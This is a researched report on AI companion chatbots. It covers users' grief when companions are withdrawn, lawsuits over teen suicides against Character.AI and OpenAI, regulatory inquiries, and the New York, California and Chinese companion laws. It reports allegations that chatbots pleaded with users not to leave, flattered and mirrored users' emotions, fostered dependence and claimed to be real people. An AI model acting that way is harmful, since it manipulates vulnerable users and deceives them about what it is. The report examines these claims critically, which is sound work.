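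Users can also face practical obstacles to saving a companion. Xiaojing, a graduate student in China, had 12 days to save one that somebody else had created. Her platform suggested taking screenshots or selecting chats by hand to import into a separate app, which was unrealistic for a two-year relationship.

Expectations could also make a good copy feel wrong. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested the complaint that GPT-4o's successors had lost their empathy, and found that they hadn't. This doesn't prove that users imagined the difference, because a new model can be just as empathetic but less funny. Researchers could learn more from a blind test in which people try to tell their original companion's unlabelled replies from a copy's.

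Repeated attempts to restore a companion can prolong the distress. One person in *"Death" of a Chatbot* kept loading archived conversations into new chats, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and described the cycle as an addiction. When that study appeared, no major platform had built a deliberate ending into its companions. Its researchers propose that companies provide one, for example by giving a character a limited lifespan that users know about from the start. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists vulnerability to a product's withdrawal and the lack of a natural end to the relationship as separate harmful traits. A fixed lifespan would partly address both, but companies that earn money from monthly subscriptions have a financial reason not to offer it.

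### A person, a pet or an online game

In De Freitas's survey, the expected loss of a companion ranked just below that of a pet. A pet has needs of its own, and friends usually understand its owner's grief. Grief for a chatbot is harder to admit, and Cheng Yu never told anyone about Ai Rui.

The comparison with human bereavement is weaker. Forum users do express sadness, depression and longing in similar words, but that doesn't establish that their grief is as deep or lasts as long. A dead husband also leaves behind a shared household, relatives and perhaps children. Replika users' loss was closer to what psychologists call ambiguous loss, in which the loved one is neither fully present nor fully gone, as when a parent with dementia no longer recognises the family. One large difference is that a company can sometimes reverse the change, which gives users a reason to protest and perhaps makes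 it harder for them to stop hoping.

When a company closes an online game, players lose a familiar world and a character they may have spent years building. Fans sometimes run their own copies of a closed game, much as companion users turn to models on their own computers. But players can still meet the friends they made in the game, while a user whose companion is withdrawn has lost the friend. Owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO at least kept its body when the company ended repairs.

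### Grieving users and angry customers

People who post about an update are not typical users. De Freitas suspects that they react more strongly than the average person, partly because they may have fewer friends offline. The Keep4o studies searched for a protest slogan, so they mostly missed people who were indifferent to GPT-4o or glad it was withdrawn. A few people can also write a large share of the posts. Lai's sample came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each.

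Grief and consumer anger are also hard to tell apart because both make people want the old product back. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over a lost friend and an English-speaking user who found that GPT-5 struggled with reasoning. Both asked for the earlier model. Demands for the old model are therefore weak evidence of attachment, and so is a rise in negative posts. The difference between expected mourning and expected disappointment among Replika users is stronger evidence, but it does not cover the people who protested about GPT-4o.

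Some grieving people may prefer to present their loss as a customer complaint. After the Chinese platforms removed their companions, users complained to the companies and in some cases sued. 冷杉RECORD interviewed more than ten people and noticed that they seemed to avoid the word "love". They said they had no emotional dependence on the characters and were defending their digital intellectual property. A researcher who sorted their posts by wording would probably have classified them as an ownership dispute. Cheng Yu would not have appeared in the data because she posted nothing. She had glanced at the online protests and decided that nobody could fight a big platform.

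## Court cases, investigations and laws

Several American families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of their children, and regulators and legislators have also begun to act. How much a legal document proves depends on the stage of the case. A complaint contains one side's allegations. A judge ruling on an early motion to dismiss assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim. A settlement ends the case without a ruling on who was right.

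### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer, 14, died by suicide in Florida in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's maker and Google that October. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and fallen in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, whose replies he may have taken as encouragement to end his life. Character.AI said that it cared deeply about users' safety. The company announced safety resources on the day of the lawsuit, according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*.

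On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. Product liability law can make a company responsible for a defective product even if the company was not careless, but courts don't usually treat words and ideas as products. Conway allowed Garcia to sue over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not over the ideas or expressions in it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman (2025) calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He adds that the First Amendment should protect design choices as a form of expression.

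Design and expression are especially hard to separate in companion apps. A notification schedule is clearly part of the app's design. A character's plea for the user to stay is clearly expression, but it is also a result of the design if the company trained the model to write replies that users will answer.

Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she accepted that users have a right to receive it, and that the company could invoke this right. Goldman thinks words strung together are obviously speech, and expected the companies to keep arguing this later in the case.

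Garcia also alleged that Google employees had warned in 2021 that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text" a language model produced. Weizenbaum had observed this tendency, known as the ELIZA effect, 55 years earlier. Conway found that the allegation could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. The long history of people confiding in machines can therefore count against a company, because it makes it harder for the company to argue that it could not have foreseen harm from such a bond. Goldman points out that Google or Character.AI may have dealt with the problem after 2021, which Conway could not consider at that stage of the case.

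Garcia also brought a claim for "unjust enrichment", alleging that the companies took monthly fees and her son's personal data, then used the data to hold his attention and collect more of it. Conway let this claim proceed too. Goldman objects that virtually every business keeps customers' data and uses it to bring them back. This is a strong objection to the claim as worded, which would also cover a bookshop that recommends novels to its regular customers.

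The parties reported a settlement in principle on 7 January 2026, before any final ruling on the merits, according to court records that Figueroa cites. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the agreement covered several families' suits. No jury decided whether the app contributed to Sewell's death, and Conway's ruling does not bind other courts.

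### Adam Raine and the cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, after their teenage son Adam died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), he first used ChatGPT for homework and other everyday tasks, and later confided in it about his mental health. The parents allege that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety, and that ChatGPT built a relationship with Adam while drawing him away from people who could have supported him. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death (MLex, *Artificial Intelligence*).

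According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), OpenAI has admitted that some of ChatGPT's safeguards might not work during longer conversations. The admission is about the product in general and is not a concession that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. But it is worrying for attached users, who are more likely than others to have such conversations.

OpenAI disputes that it is responsible. In a court filing, which LexisNexis quotes from an NBC report, the company blames "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that the complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. Until a court examines the full record, the published excerpts remain evidence selected by one side.

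The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) joined the Raine case with 11 others on 3 February and paused them all until a judge was assigned to coordinate them. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raine family opposed it. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that lawyers expected 50 or more. The litigation could last for years. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that on 1 December the families were still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible.

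The lawyers who asked for the coordination listed features that they say fostered dependency:

- a memory that accumulates intimate details
- humanlike mannerisms that convey empathy
- flattery that mirrors and affirms the user's emotions
- pressure to continue the conversation
- availability at any hour

De Freitas uses several of the same features to explain why people become attached to companions. Kirk's team varied a chatbot's warmth in an experiment and found that warmth increased attachment but did not change average emotional health. Either side could use this result if these cases reach trial, but the participants were paid adults, who are a poor model of a teenager in crisis.

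Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* argues that the Raine case shows a systemic problem, because OpenAI markets ChatGPT as a general-purpose assistant rather than as entertainment. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes similar accusations in suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. These are also allegations, and the eight complaints are not independent, because they share lawyers and long identical passages.

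### Why single deaths cannot show frequency

A chat history can show what a person told a chatbot, how it replied, and whether it offered help or discouraged the person from talking to family. If the records confirm the families' accounts, they will show one way a chatbot can contribute to a death. That would be enough reason to fix the fault without waiting for another death.

Fifty lawsuits, however, are almost no evidence of how often this happens, and they cannot show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number of suicides among its users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 81,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect.

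The number of harmful cases could be much higher than the number of suits, because many families never see the chats or call a lawyer. It could also be lower, since some suits may fail. Lawsuits also don't show how often chatbots help to prevent deaths, as 30 student Replika users described in an earlier survey. To estimate how common harm is, researchers would need health records for large groups of similar people who used chatbots differently, or records from before and after a major change such as the withdrawal of GPT-4o.

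### An inquiry and a fine

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The companies were Alphabet, Character.AI's maker, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they do with personal information from conversations.

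The answers to the FTC's questions could fill a gap in the papers from Chai and Meta, which report retention and activity but not wellbeing. If a company had measured both engagement and wellbeing, and released the more engaging version despite signs of harm, that would be much stronger evidence about its motives than an outside audit can provide. But the FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and such studies are slow. Its study of social media and video services ran from December 2020 to September 2024. No findings from the companion inquiry appear to be public yet.

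Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023, and fined the company €5 million in 2025. The authority found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for processing the data, had not informed users adequately and had no effective way to keep children out. The fine was for how Luka handled personal data, so the case did not settle whether a company may encourage people to fall in love with its product.

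Data protection law still applies to part of the business model, because companies use conversations to improve their chatbots and target advertising. The AI Accountability Lab reviewed the terms of five companion apps and found that Linky and Nomi claimed the right to use personal data for "any purpose". Replika described training its AI on user data as necessary to provide the service, which implies that users cannot refuse. All five acknowledged using tracking data for advertising. The lab considers these clear violations of British and European law that regulators could act on now. But none of the five providers is based in Britain or the European Union, and only Replika has appointed the EU representative that the law requires. Regulators may struggle to collect fines from the others.

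### Three companion laws

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, California's SB 243 in January 2026, and China's rules on humanlike interactive AI on 15 July 2026. TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* describes some of the Chinese rules. Entries marked "draft" in the table come from the more detailed version that China's internet regulator published for comment in December 2025.

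| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Gives humanlike replies, can meet social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations | Simulates a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and discussing personal matters | Imitates human personality and communication, and interacts emotionally (draft) |
| Disclosure that it is AI | When a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human; always for known minors | At the start, though not more than once a day, and every three hours of continued use | At first use and when a user seems overly dependent (draft) |
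| Crisis response | A published protocol on suicide and self-harm, with referrals to crisis services | A protocol to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | A human takes over and contacts a guardian or emergency contact (draft) |
| Minors | Break reminders every three hours and measures against sexual content | No separate rules | Limits on AI romance; guardian's consent for emotional companionship (draft) |
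| Fostering dependence | No general limit | No general limit | Companies may not induce emotional dependence or addiction |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Companion services must undergo safety evaluations |

The American definitions are based on how a chatbot relates to its users, and neither mentions how the provider makes money. In 2005, Laura, the exercise adviser that remembered its users and asked how they were, would have come close to meeting New York's definition. Judging by these definitions, lawmakers think memory and an ongoing relationship are the features that need regulating, and a free companion run by a charity would have to follow the same rules as Replika.

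California's definition probably covers ChatGPT, because the law's exemption for purposes such as customer service or productivity applies only to chatbots that companies use for nothing else. It is less clear whether New York's does, since it requires a system designed to simulate a relationship in all three of the ways listed. A company might try to avoid New York's law by stopping its chatbot from asking unprompted emotional questions, which could be useful in itself.

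#### Which rules reach the business model

An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed this requirement before the law passed. From July 2027, companies must report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how long users stay or how much they spend.

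The Chinese rules go much further. According to TechRadar, they forbid AI services to "excessively cater to users" or damage users' real relationships. The draft also barred companies from designing services to addict users or replace human contact, and from obstructing users who want to leave. The ban on obstruction would apply to chatbots that plead with users not to go, a behavior auditors have recorded. The draft also required separate consent before a company could train models on users' conversations, which would limit the kind of feedback loop that Chai and Meta built.

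American legislators have less room to copy such rules. If a court decides that a companion's replies are speech, a law against excessive warmth could violate the First Amendment. A law requiring a short factual notice is easier to defend, which may partly explain why the American laws rely so heavily on notices. A ban on slot-machine-style rewards or hidden cancellation buttons would also raise fewer First Amendment problems, because it would not restrict what the chatbot says.

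### Reminding people of what they know

A notice that a companion is artificial can help people who think it is a real person. Garcia alleged that Character.AI offered characters that "insist they are real people", and researchers who audited Linky could not always tell whether a message came from a character or another user. Children may also be less sure than adults whether a companion is artificial.

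Many attached users, though, know that they are talking to a program, as Weizenbaum's secretary did, and Namvarpour and colleagues found that this knowledge does not prevent grief. California does not require a notice to adults like these, because nobody has misled them, while New York requires one even though they already know what it says.

If people respond socially to chatbots out of habit, as Nass and Moon suggest, a well-timed reminder that the chatbot isn't human might make them stop and think. But a person who has just confided something painful might take the reminder as a rejection, as some Replika users took their companions' refusals in 2023. Researchers could test both possibilities by randomly assigning companion users to see reminders or not, then measuring dependence and distress over several months.

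The timing of the reminders could also limit their effect. Character.AI said its active users averaged about two hours a day, so many would not reach a reminder that appears after three hours of continued use. Microsoft made XiaoIce's users take a break after 30 minutes, years before these laws existed.

Notices might help more if they told users something they did not already know. A user may know that a character is artificial without realising that a reply is an advertisement, or that the company trained the model to prolong conversations. De Freitas's later research suggests that people resist manipulation better when they recognise it.

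Figueroa argues for separating advertising from companionship using Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that each social setting has its own norms about how information may be used. For example, a woman who tells a friend that she can't sleep does not expect the friend to tell a mattress company. Figueroa thinks the loss to any one user may look trivial, but that advertising in companion chats could corrupt intimate conversation if millions of people encounter it. Neither California's nor New York's companion chatbot law specifically addresses this problem.

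### Tighter rules and lost support

People can want tighter consumer law without wanting to ban companions. Figueroa's proposal would let users keep their relationships with companions but prevent hidden selling within them. The AI Accountability Lab wants regulators to enforce existing privacy and consumer protection rules, which would apply to companion apps as they do to shops. These arguments do not depend on proof that companions make people lonelier, because a subscription that is hard to cancel is unfair even to a customer who is happy with the product.

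Stricter rules can still deprive people of support they value. The therapist quoted in TechRadar's headline said that being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful. The trials support this view for short-term relief. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on companion chatbots for minors, because he feared it could amount to a total ban.

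China's rules do not prohibit AI companions, but they can still cause some users to lose theirs. Cheng Yu, the restaurant owner in Shandong, was an adult, but her platform deleted her companion on the day the rules took effect. Companies find "emotional dependence" hard to assess, since a user who chats every night may be withdrawing from friends or gaining the confidence to see them. Deleting characters costs a company less than assessing its users, and the fear of punishment gives it another reason to delete them.

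Narrower rules would reduce this risk. An inspector can quickly check whether a companion begs users to stay, an app hides its cancel button, or a character recommends products without labelling them as advertisements. A company could correct all three without removing the character. Such rules would do little for somebody dependent on a companion that uses none of these tactics, and they would not have saved Ai Rui. Neither American law requires companies to warn users before changing or withdrawing a companion, although users' distress after such changes is among the better-documented effects of these products.
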